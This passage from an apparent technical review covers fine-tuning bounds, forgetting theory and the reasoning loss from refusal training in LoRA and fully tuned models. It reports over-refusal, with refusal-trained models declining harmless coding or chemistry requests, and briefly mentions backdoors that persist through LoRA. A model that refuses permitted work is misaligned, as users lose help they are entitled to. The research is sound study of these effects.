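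Lotfi and colleagues also found looser guarantees for the versions of LLaMA 2 tuned for dialogue. With weights rounded to 2 bits, the limit on the average loss rose from 4.28 to 4.54 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 4.52 to 4.77 for the 13-billion one. This looks like an alignment tax on next-token prediction. Most of the increase must come from the chat models' higher measured loss on the text, because the chat and original models have the same number of weights at the same precision, so their descriptions should be almost equally long. The length of the fine-tuning update plays no part. The bound reflects the lost ability because they tested next-token prediction directly.

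Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is the most favourable case so far because very small updates can work there. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds for Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They first trained a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They then trained a student with a TinyLoRA adapter on its own answers, using the teacher's probabilities as a training signal at every token. The student had 3,984 trainable parameters, which they rounded to five values and compressed to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

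The mathematics student's update took 7,726 bits and its training set had 456,285 problems, so the basic formula gives a gap of 0.08. Zhu and colleagues had to allow a slightly larger gap, because a language model samples its answers at random and they estimated its accuracy from a subset of the problems. In the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Standard LoRA adapters for the same model took too many bits to give any useful bound, even after rounding.

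The bound depends on the length of the final update, not on how it was found, so the teacher's size didn't weaken the student's guarantee. A developer can therefore train a large adapter and compress the result afterwards. Training TinyLoRA directly with rewards, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average.

The changes made by supervised fine-tuning may take more bits to describe than those made by GRPO. When Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with each method to the same accuracy in three-digit addition, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO. They also planted two-digit secrets in the answers of another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the secret bits, while GRPO stored none because it could reward only answers that the model happened to sample.

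### New examples, not old abilities

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests and lets training set a single bit. The model is unchanged if the bit is 0 and refuses every request if it is 1. Training selects 1 because that setting makes no errors on 10,000 harmful requests. With L = 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1.4% on new harmful requests. This guarantee is correct, but the model can no longer translate a sentence or add two numbers, because it refuses those requests too.

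No developer would build that choice into training, but ordinary parameters can produce much the same result. For example, one trainable number could be added to the score of the word that opens a refusal. If that number grows large enough, every answer will start with a refusal. At 16 bits, the number has a bound of 2.7%. In a real case, Tcheng and Zhu's robot adapter destroyed most of the robot's ability at other tasks, even though its 256 parameters fit in about 4,100 bits.

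The counterexample works because "test error" means error on new examples of the tuning task. Suppose instead that 6,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmless and came with proper answers. If the original model answers every request properly, including the harmful ones, its training error would be 40%, compared with 60% for refusing everything, so training would leave the bit at 0. The guarantee would then also cover answers to harmless questions of the same kind, because they would be part of the task, but it still wouldn't cover translation.

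Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold in a new domain without labelled examples from it. With such examples, they prove a separate bound that does not depend on the length of the update. The developer has already chosen the model, so the bound does not need to account for selecting a candidate that scored well by chance. The margin depends only on the number of test problems and samples, so it would be the same for a full fine-tune that changed billions of weights as for the one-bit update.

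They applied this second bound to each student in the three domains it had not trained on. In nine of the twelve cases, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy in general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's. The worst result was for the student trained on database queries, whose guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the original model's, though part of that shortfall is the margin the bound subtracts. These results are encouraging about transfer, but they come from testing the students in each domain, not from the shortness of their updates.

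A bound on forgetting needs a term that connects the two tasks. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, derived one for learners that hold a probability distribution over models, Q before the new training and Q′ after it:

old-task error ≤ new-task training error + KL(Q′‖Q)/λ + (1/λ) ln E[ exp( λ(old-task error − new-task training error) ) ]

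The constant λ can be any positive number. E averages over models drawn from Q, and the exponent contains each model's two errors. The KL divergence compares distributions over whole models, not over a model's possible answers. If Q gives a model with an L-bit update the probability 2⁻ᴸ and the new training produces that model, the KL term is L ln 2/λ, so a short update makes this part of the bound small.

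The last term measures how far the two tasks conflict. It is large when Q includes models that do well on the new task and badly on the old one. In the one-bit example, let Q give the original model and the refuser a probability of one half each. The original has an error of 0 on the old task and 1 on the new, and the refuser has the reverse. After training settles on the refuser, the first term is 0, the second is ln 2/λ, and all three add up to ln(e^λ + e^−λ)/λ. This sum exceeds 1 for every λ, so the bound is consistent with the refuser's loss of every old ability, which is an error of 1 on the old task.

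The argument therefore also needs the assumption that models with short descriptions that succeed at the tuning task keep the old abilities. For one idealised learner, Friedman and Meir prove that if the disagreement term is at most ε, expected forgetting is at most 2ε plus a term that shrinks with more examples. They acknowledge that the disagreement can be hard to measure. For refusal training, the disagreement depends on how far dangerous and harmless questions rely on the same features, which we can't determine by counting bits.

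Other theories of forgetting need a similar link between tasks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives a bound that falls when the gradients of earlier and later tasks point in similar directions, so a training step for the new task also tends to help with the old ones. Its bounds also depend on the learning rate.

### Compressing an adapter after training

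Even without a guarantee, compression might remove harmful parts of an update in practice. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training LoRA adapters and compressing them afterwards. They first measured how many bits an adapter needs. If L₀ is the original model's loss on held-out examples, L₁ the loss with the full adapter and Lᵣ the loss with the adapter compressed to r bits per value, the retained share of the gain is

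(L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L₁)

The behavioural rate is the smallest r that retains at least 90%. David and colleagues calculated r from the size of the actual file, including everything needed to decode it. A better compression method could give a lower rate.

The rate depended strongly on the original model. Keeping 90% of the gain from the same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with extra mathematical training. Labelling items in financial reports had the lowest rate of three tasks on six models, but on Qwen2.5-7B mathematics had a lower rate. So a behaviour does not require a fixed number of bits, and a capacity limit that suits one model may not suit another.

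Compression could also lose the behaviour even when the error in the weights was small. At about one bit per value, one method of compressing a Mistral-7B adapter had a slightly smaller average error in the weights than another but kept only 3% of the gain on GSM8K, while the other kept 86%. The first method saved space by deleting rows of the adapter that were small but important.

To create an adapter with a harmful component, David and colleagues paired each of 32,000 mathematics problems with the worked solution to a different problem, but kept the problem's own correct final answer. Training on this data cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then discarded half of the adapter's 16 directions and rounded the remaining values to one bit each. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, which is higher than the original model's and about the same as after training on the correct solutions.

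The repair was less complete in smaller models. Even harsher compression, to a single direction at one bit per value, raised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 9.4% to 25.0%, just above its original 23.0% but far below the 45.2% it reached with correct solutions.

Other ways of reducing the same damaged adapter help to explain the repair. These are averages over three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B:

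| Version of the update | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.6 |
| Full update at 16 bits | 23.8 |
| Full update at 1 bit | 65.1 |
| Strongest direction only, at 16 bits | 42.8 |
| Strongest direction only, at 1 bit | 83.2 |
| Random rank-1 projection, at 16 bits | 80.1 |
| Full update, scaled to the size of its strongest direction | 23.9 |

Rank alone can't account for these figures, since the strongest direction gave 42.8% accuracy at full precision and 83.2% when rounded to one bit. Much of the difference arises because rounding also shrinks the update. When David and colleagues kept the strongest direction at full precision but multiplied it by a suitable factor below 1, they recovered most of the accuracy. The one-bit version was still slightly more accurate when the two updates were the same size.

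A simple approximation shows how shrinking can lift a damaged model above the original. Multiply the whole update by α, so that α = 0 is the original model and α = 1 the fully tuned one. For small changes, performance varies as

gain = aα − bα²/2

where a measures how much the first small step helps and b how quickly further steps start to hurt. The gain is largest at α = a/b and turns negative beyond twice that value. If a/b is 0.3, the full update leaves the model worse than before, while any version scaled to less than 0.6 improves it. Lin and colleagues made use of the same kind of curve when they moved tuned weights part of the way back.

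The effect of removing capacity depended on which directions were removed, so uniform shrinking isn't the whole explanation either. Scaling the full update down to the size of its strongest direction had no effect, while the strongest direction alone, at the same size, gave 42.8%. This control tested only one amount of shrinking, and a stronger reduction might have worked. But when David and colleagues switched groups of directions on and off, the strongest ones generally did the most harm and those in the middle of the range helped.

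They also tested whether training a small adapter would have avoided the damage. They trained adapters of rank 1, 2, 4 and 16 on the mismatched solutions, then compressed all of them to rank 1 at one bit per value. The adapter trained at rank 1 scored about 60%, well below the original model, and the others scored 78% to 81%. All four compressed adapters had the same form and nearly the same length, so a compression bound can't distinguish them. The bound would also be useless here because the compressed file is 0.40 megabytes, or about 3.2 million bits. With 32,000 examples, the basic formula allows a gap of about 6, and a gap in accuracy can't exceed 1.

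This is evidence against the simplest version of the restriction hypothesis, that a tight limit during training keeps the useful part of an update and leaves out the rest. When training was limited to rank 1 from the start, useful and harmful changes had to share one direction in each matrix. Training with more capacity may have separated them, so that compression could remove the harmful changes and keep the useful ones, but David and colleagues say their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

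They also compared the repaired adapter with one trained on correct solutions (the clean model), using 72 tests of other abilities. On harder mathematics, the repaired model kept 97% of the original's accuracy and the clean model kept 44%. Some of that gap is probably due to the answer format. The multiple-choice tests allowed 32 tokens for an answer, and the clean model had learned to write out its working. It scored 1% on four-option high-school mathematics questions, far below chance. The drop was smaller on MATH-500, which allowed 1,024 tokens. There, the original model scored 58.5%, the clean model 49.5% and the repaired model 59.0%.

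The two adapters differed in their training data as well as in compression, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter length caused the better retention. Scaling the clean update to a matching size did not remove the difference, which suggests that size alone was not responsible. David and colleagues caution that the result does not establish a general link between short descriptions and better behaviour on other tasks. The damage they repaired had also been introduced deliberately, and they leave open whether the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning are similarly concentrated in a few directions.

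## How a low-rank update can leave older abilities intact

Whether an update damages older abilities depends on how the old and new tasks share the model's weights. Researchers have studied this in models small enough to solve on paper. In the simplest of them, limiting the update's rank protects the old task, but stopping full fine-tuning early also protects it.

### Two tasks in one matrix

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses a simplified model to explain why low-rank refusal training did little harm to the reasoning models in its experiments. The simplified model is a single matrix W, which turns an input vector into an output vector. A base task stands for the ability worth keeping, such as reasoning, and a new task stands for safety.

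The two tasks depend on orthogonal sets of input directions. For example, the base task might use the first 500 entries of the input and the new task the next 500. In each task's data, the entries that task uses carry a strong signal with standard deviation s. All other entries contain faint noise with standard deviation σ, which doesn't affect the right answer.

W then has two parts that matter: W₁, the weights that read the base task's entries, and W₂, the weights that read the new task's entries. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the ideal values of these parts, the average squared errors are

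base loss = s²‖W₁ − Θ₁‖² + σ²‖W₂‖²

new loss = s²‖W₂ − Θ₂‖² + σ²‖W₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Xue and Mirzasoleiman let s and σ differ between the tasks, but using the same values for both keeps the formulas short. They also put the tasks on the same scale, so that a matrix of zeros has a loss of C on either one. Fine-tuning starts from a perfect base model, with W₁ = Θ₁ and W₂ = 0, and tries to lower only the new loss.

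The harm comes from the last term of the new loss. In the fine-tuning data, the base task's entries contain only noise, which W₁ turns into errors in the output. Shrinking W₁ reduces those errors, so if full fine-tuning runs until the loss stops falling, it sets W₂ to Θ₂ and W₁ to zero. By Theorem 6.1, the new loss is then zero and the base loss is at least C. However faint the noise, the tuned model is no better at the base task than a matrix of zeros.

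### What a limit on rank changes

A LoRA adapter can add only r rank-one components to W. Each one can either copy a component of Θ₂ into W₂, which lowers the new loss by s² times the square of that component's singular value, or cancel a component of W₁, which lowers it by σ² times the square of that component's singular value. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, copying a component lowers the loss a hundred times as much as cancelling an equally strong one. A converged adapter therefore learns the whole new task before it cancels any component of W₁, as long as the strongest component of W₁ is less than ten times as strong as the weakest component of Θ₂.

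An adapter with too little rank can't learn the new task. By Theorem 6.2,

new loss ≥ C · (1 − r / stable rank of Θ₂)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. If the new task has a stable rank of 8, a rank-2 adapter leaves at least three quarters of it unlearned.

An adapter with too much rank has components left over once it has copied all of Θ₂. Training uses this surplus to cancel the strongest components of W₁, because those turn the noise into the largest errors. No single component accounts for more than 1/(stable rank) of a matrix's sum of squares, which leads to Theorem 6.3:

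base loss ≤ C · (r − rank of Θ₂) / (stable rank of Θ₁) + a small noise term

The noise term is 0.01C when s = 1 and σ = 0.1, and full fine-tuning adds it too. A base task that spreads its weight over many directions can therefore lose a few of them without much harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated three base tasks with different stable ranks and looked for adapter ranks that kept both losses at or below 0.05. The middle column below applies their theorem to a surplus of 3, without the noise term.

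| Stable rank of the base task | Limit on the base loss | Adapter ranks that worked in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.025C | A wide range |
| 15.5 | 0.19C | A narrow range |
| 1.2 | No useful limit (2.5C) | None |

In the last case even a surplus of one does severe damage, because the strongest component holds 1/1.2, or 83%, of the base task's sum of squares. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also proved that, apart from the noise term, the damage is at least C times the surplus divided by the rank of Θ₁. In this model, surplus rank always does some damage by the time training converges, and full fine-tuning has enough surplus to cancel the whole base task.

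This is a simple example of the restriction hypothesis, though applying the hypothesis to a language model takes more guesswork. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier studies in which refusal depended on one or a few directions, but they infer that reasoning has a high stable rank from its complexity alone.

The theorem also counts the surplus from the exact rank of Θ₂, which includes even its weakest components. A task with a stable rank of 1.2 can have an exact rank in the hundreds. In the simulation, the components' strengths decline gradually, so the harm begins when cancelling the strongest base component reduces the error more than copying the next new component would.

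### Stopping before the damage

The theorems describe only the end of training. The rates of learning and forgetting before then follow from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's formula for gradient descent, though this calculation is not in their paper. With step size η, each step of full fine-tuning multiplies the remaining error in W₂ by 1 − 2ηs² and multiplies W₁ by 1 − 2ησ². The model therefore learns the new task at a rate set by s² and loses the base task at a rate set by σ².

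With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.995. After t steps, the shrinking of W₁ has added C(1 − 0.995ᵗ)² to the base loss:

| Steps | New task still unlearned | Damage to the base task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001C | 0.0006C |
| 10 | 0.000001C | 0.002C |
| 100 | Effectively 0 | 0.16C |
| 1,000 | Effectively 0 | 0.99C |

After 10 steps, the model has learned the new task and kept nearly all of its ability on the base task. From then on, the new loss can fall only if training removes the errors that W₁ makes from noise, which amount to about 0.009C. Another 990 steps remove those errors but destroy the model's ability on the base task.

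Early stopping therefore protects the base task without any limit on rank. It does better than the converged adapter with a surplus of 3, which could lose up to 0.025C when the base task has a stable rank of 118.5. An adapter of exactly the right rank would do slightly better, but developers don't know the right rank in advance. Early stopping should also protect an adapter with surplus rank, because the gradient that pushes the surplus towards the base task is just as weak.

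The strength of the noise determines how long the safe period lasts. Without noise, W₁ never changes, and full fine-tuning preserves the base task however long it runs. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) likewise identifies cases in which linear models trained to convergence forget nothing, and others in which they forget as much as possible. With σ = 0.5, forgetting would already reach 0.54C after ten steps, and early stopping would be a poor remedy. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that the noise is much weaker than the signal, which makes the safe period long.

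So the theorems give a reason to limit rank only if training continues well after the model has learned the new task. Fine-tuning usually makes a few passes through its data. That may be enough for the model to learn every refusal in a small dataset without reaching the much later stage at which it loses the old task.

There is also evidence that real tasks don't separate this cleanly. Stopping early barely reduces performance on the new task in the linear model, but it lowered the reward in Lin and colleagues' preference tuning. This suggests that their model was still learning the new behaviour while it was losing old abilities, as it would if both relied on some of the same features.

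### The size of the adapter

Without the noise, surplus rank no longer does harm. In *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) studied a linear classifier whose old and new inputs are at right angles, or nearly so. They added a penalty on the size of the adapter's matrices A and B, similar to the weight decay commonly used with LoRA. The adapter needs a rank at least equal to the number of classes in the fine-tuning data, but allowing a higher rank doesn't change the best adapter.

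Forgetting in this model depends on the adapter's size. Xu and colleagues measured it by the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right class and that of its closest rival, divided by the overall size of the weights. If the old and new inputs are exactly at right angles and the new data cover all the old classes, then

share of the old margin lost = 1 − p / √(a² + p²)

where p is the size of the pretrained weights and a the size of the adapter, each being the square root of a sum of squares. An adapter a tenth the size of the pretrained weights costs 0.5% of the margin, and one of equal size costs 29%. A weaker penalty allows a larger adapter, which improves the margin on the new data and reduces it on the old.

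However, the lost margin is a mild form of forgetting. The adapter outputs zero for every old input, so the classifier's scores on those inputs do not change. The margin falls only because the total size of the weights has grown.

In the exact case, the separation between the tasks preserves the old answers, so low rank isn't responsible for this protection either. Each step of full fine-tuning in a linear classifier adds multiples of the new inputs to the rows of W. Those inputs are at right angles to the old ones, so a full update would also leave the old scores unchanged. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present their theory as an explanation of LoRA's resistance to forgetting.

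### Tasks that share features

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, allow the two tasks to overlap and track the errors throughout training. Their network has ten hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and squashes the result. The network first learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with five hidden units, then a second teacher whose features resemble the first's to a degree c. The researchers set c between 0 (unrelated features) and 1 (identical features).

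For the second task, they freeze the first layer of weights and train a LoRA adapter on it, together with a new output layer. The old output layer stays frozen, so any forgetting must come from the adapter's changes to the shared first layer. With very many inputs, random fluctuations average out, and a finite set of differential equations gives the error on both tasks throughout training. The predictions closely match simulations with 1,000 inputs.

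Marchetta and colleagues varied the adapter's rank from 1 to 10 with c at 0.5. Performance on the second task improved up to about rank 5, the number of features in the second teacher. Above that rank, forgetting of the first task kept growing with almost no further gain on the second. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theorem implies the same result, but Marchetta and colleagues found it in a training run of limited length and without assuming that the tasks are orthogonal.

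With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, forgetting was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar (intermediate values of c). Unrelated tasks hardly interfere with each other, and nearly identical tasks can use the same features. Moderately similar tasks use shared features but need to change them.

A low rank does not steer the update away from those features. To check this in a deeper network, Marchetta and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on one set of classes and then adapted it to another. At every rank, about half of the update fell on the half of the network's channels that mattered most for the first task, as would be expected by chance.

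In the small network, changing which hidden units were frozen, while keeping the rank and the number of frozen units the same, led to less forgetting than ordinary LoRA in some cases and more in others. The direction of an update therefore matters separately from its capacity. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reaches a similar view by studying backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model and that a defender wants it to forget. Full fine-tuning on a clean task tends to overwrite backdoors, while LoRA often leaves them working, and the paper argues that low rank alone does not explain the difference well.

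The adapter's starting values also matter. Marchetta and colleagues reversed LoRA's usual start by setting A to zero and giving B a fixed pattern. They explain that in their model the usual start causes catastrophic forgetting because the random values in A disrupt the features the network learned for the first task. Both versions have the same rank and number of trainable parameters, so neither can account for the difference in forgetting.

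LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also depended on how thoroughly the network had learned the first task. In the main analysis, first-task training stopped before individual hidden units had specialised in particular features of the teacher, and LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. When Marchetta and colleagues trained the network on the first task 40 times longer, until the units had specialised, LoRA forgot as much as full fine-tuning at equal performance on the second task. The set-up probably contributed to this result, because the new output layer was initially connected only to units that the first task used.

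The result still conflicts with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's model, in which fine-tuning starts from a perfectly learned base task and LoRA has a large advantage. LoRA does better in their linear model because the new task has its own weights, so LoRA can leave the old ones unchanged. In the specialised network, both methods learned the second task by changing units that the first task relied on.

The comparison in ResNet-18 gives an idea of how much of LoRA's retention is a real improvement. The network learned six sets of classes in turn, and each method used its best learning rate:

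| Method | Accuracy on new tasks just after learning them (%) | Later change in accuracy on earlier tasks (points) | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.1 | −15.9 | 74.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 85.9 | −11.9 | 75.2 |

LoRA forgot less but also learned less, and the final averages differed by less than the variation between runs. Marchetta and colleagues also compared forgetting at the point where each method had made the same progress on the new task. LoRA still forgot less, but not by enough to produce a clear difference in overall accuracy.

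### The angle between the tasks

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that rank affects forgetting only when the tasks pull the weights in similar directions. The gradients from one task's training span a subspace of possible weight changes. Steele takes the smallest angle θ between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's, and suggests that the rank that counts is

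effective rank = min( r, k / (1 − cos θ) )

where k is a positive constant. Suppose k is 1. At an angle of 10 degrees the second term is 66, so raising an adapter's rank from 4 to 32 has its full effect. At 60 degrees the second term is 2, and the same increase changes nothing. In Steele's data, the correlation between rank and forgetting was 0.68 at small angles and 0.12 at large ones.

The idea that rank stops mattering at large angles rests on an observation, not a proof. The gradients of rank-16 adapters had an effective rank of only about 1.3, so most of the available rank was idle. In artificial tasks, forgetting then varied by less than 1% as the rank rose from 1 to 32. The results on real tasks were less tidy. These are the average losses in accuracy on earlier tasks:

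| Adapter rank | Image classes (CIFAR-100) | Language tests (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 8 | 13.5 points | 11.1 points |
| 16 | 12.7 points | 10.8 points |

Steele describes forgetting as approximately independent of rank, but on the images the rank-4 adapter forgot roughly a third less than the rank-8 one. Three ranks with three to five runs each are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

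Steele also gives a law for the amount of forgetting:

forgetting = α(1 − cos² θ) + β

The fitted α was 1.93, so forgetting rises as the angle between tasks grows and is greatest at right angles. The derivation doesn't predict this, because its first-order term, the immediate effect of the update on the old task's loss, is proportional to cos θ and disappears at right angles. Steele acknowledges that the direction of the relationship comes from fitting the data, and suggests that the more distinct tasks in the experiments were also easier to forget. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, the overall correlation had the opposite sign, at −0.51, and became positive only when layers were analyzed separately. Eight to ten pairs are too few to settle the direction, so the law is a weak guide to which tasks will interfere.

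### Agreements and conflicts

In the theories of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Marchetta and colleagues, and Steele, the effect of rank depends on the tasks, so none implies that a certain number of trainable parameters is safe for every task. According to the first two, an adapter needs about as much rank as the new task has important directions, and any more rank increases forgetting.

Steele expects surplus rank to have little effect when the tasks are well separated, but in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's model it does damage even when they are at right angles. Timing could explain the difference. In the linear model, surplus rank does harm only once training begins to remove the small errors caused by noise. Until then it should stay almost unused, like the surplus rank in Steele's adapters. No one has tested this explanation by following surplus directions through a long fine-tuning run.

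Timing doesn't resolve the conflict between Steele's findings and those of Marchetta and colleagues. When c is 0.5, the matching features of the two teachers are 60 degrees apart. Steele found that rank stopped mattering above about 38 degrees, yet forgetting in the two-task network kept growing with rank up to rank 10. The two angles are not strictly comparable, because the 60-degree angle is between features and Steele's is between gradients.

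The theories also differ on which pairs of tasks interfere most. Under Steele's law, forgetting is greatest for tasks at right angles, while the two-task network forgot most at intermediate similarity after brief training. After long training, its forgetting increased as the tasks became less alike. Once the second task has taken over the units that served the first, the old ability survives only as far as the two tasks need the same features. Steele's law may hold when a network overwrites old features and fail when it can learn the new task with other units.

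In refusal training, whether a low-rank update preserves an older ability may therefore depend on the ability. Solving an equation may share few features with recognising a dangerous request, as in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's model, while answering a harmless chemistry question may share many, as in the two-task network at intermediate similarity. Low-rank refusal training could then preserve a model's mathematical ability but still cause it to refuse harmless chemistry questions.

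## Low-rank refusal training of reasoning models

The strongest experimental evidence that restricting capacity reduces the alignment tax comes from training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually make one by training a chat model further on worked solutions or on problems with checkable answers. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers may add refusal training afterwards. The reasoning ability lost during refusal training is called the safety tax.

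### The size of the safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the loss in *Safety Tax*. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct, and fully fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests for five passes, comparing two sets of training answers. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, every answer opens with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then declines. In one example, given in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the user asks for the actor Bill Murray's home address. In SafeChain, the answers contain long chains of thought. Huang and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 new harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection and used a classifier to judge the answers.

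| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal with eight GPUs almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average score on the three tests by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but it reduced harmful answers less, and the model still gave them to 31% of the requests.

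Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of both by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's accuracy by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 51% to 42%. It lowered the other's accuracy by 8 points and did not make it safer.

### Training with rank-1 adapters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal training with LoRA. They used three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its reasoning model R1: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They put rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers only, which gave the 14-billion model about 2.7 million trainable parameters, or one for every 5,400 weights.

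The safety evaluation used 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the Llama-Guard-3 model classified the answers. Tests with BeaverTails showed the same pattern. The reasoning evaluation used AIME 2024, GPQA and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but reduced their reasoning accuracy, while LoRA made them nearly as safe and largely preserved their accuracy. The best LoRA versions of the 7-billion-parameter model outscored the original on every reasoning test, but scored about 3 percentage points lower on safety than full fine-tuning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and lost a little accuracy on each test. The improvements over the original 7-billion-parameter model may be partly luck, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman picked the best of ten saved versions and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.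 The difference in accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning is much harder to explain by luck.

The comparison may not have been fair to full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every run, the same rate Huang and colleagues had used for full fine-tuning, and they don't describe searching for the best rate for each method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts by safety. Switching to learning rates selected on validation data raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6, so the choice of learning rates can change the outcome of such a comparison.

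The LoRA runs were also longer, with ten passes through the data instead of the five used for full fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter LoRA runs used smaller batches as well, so with 1,000 examples they took about 2,500 training steps, compared with 625 for full fine-tuning. The extra steps may have helped LoRA catch up with full fine-tuning on safety, but they can't easily explain why it forgot less, since longer training usually increases forgetting.

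Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved each model only once per pass through the training data, so the earliest saved version of the fully fine-tuned model had already trained for about 125 steps. In their linear theory, full fine-tuning learns the new task long before it damages the old one. If something similar happened here, the best fully fine-tuned model may have existed partway through the first pass, before they saved anything. Saving the model every few steps would test this.

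### Refusals that count as lost reasoning

A model can fail a programming test because it can't solve the problem or because it refuses to try. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their fully fine-tuned model often refused. The testing software they adapted normally starts each of the model's answers with a sentence announcing a Python script. They removed this sentence because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise have refused, and made the other models skip their chain of thought. They suspect the sentence is why an earlier study measured high coding accuracy in a fully fine-tuned model. If they are right, the fully fine-tuned model still had much of its coding ability but didn't use it.

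These refusals are a real part of the alignment tax, since a user gets no code either way. But they differ from the damage described by the restriction hypothesis, in which unnecessary changes disrupt the weights used for reasoning. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything fits the training data perfectly. The fixed opening thought could cause a similar problem in mathematics if the model learns to cut its thinking short on every question. Counting refusals and measuring chain-of-thought length would show how much of the tax comes from these habits.

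The safety scores can't be used to detect such refusals because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, Llama-Guard-3 labels a refusal as safe even when the request was harmless. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't use a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the LoRA models may also refuse too much outside the reasoning tests. Their GPQA scores are mildly reassuring, because GPQA includes chemistry questions and a model that refused all chemistry would have done badly, but exam questions seldom resemble requests for dangerous help.

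### Which parts of the model to train

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured how many directions full fine-tuning had changed. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of the update was about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter could teach the same refusals, so full fine-tuning made a much broader update than the behaviour needed. This supports the second claim of the restriction hypothesis but not the third, that the excess caused the damage. A more direct test of the third claim would be to keep only the strongest directions of the full update and check whether reasoning recovered, as David and colleagues did with their damaged mathematics adapter.

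In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters of rank 1, 4 and 8 gave similar results. Rank 64 reduced accuracy on GPQA and made the model less safe. Over a whole training run, rank 1 had the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on AIME, and nearly the best on GPQA. The lower accuracy at rank 64 fits the linear theory, in which training uses surplus rank to cancel parts of the old task.

The theory doesn't explain why safety also fell, or why full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. Adapter scaling may also have contributed. The researchers used the same learning rate at both ranks and kept α at 16, so LoRA multiplied the product BA by 16 at rank 1 but by only 0.25 at rank 64. This could have made the model learn refusals more slowly at high rank.

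They then kept the rank at 1 and varied which parts of the model had adapters. Adding adapters to the attention layers made little difference. Each MLP layer has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projections worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming tests, while adapting only the gate or down projections worked worse. Adapters in the middle third of the layers gave a better trade-off than adapters in the first or last third, and nearly as good a trade-off as adapters in every layer.

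A low parameter count alone can't account for LoRA's success. The trade-off depended on which of the three projections was trained, even though a rank-1 adapter has the same number of trainable parameters on each. The counts match because the projections have the same dimensions, except that the down projection's input and output sizes are swapped.

### Why so little capacity was enough

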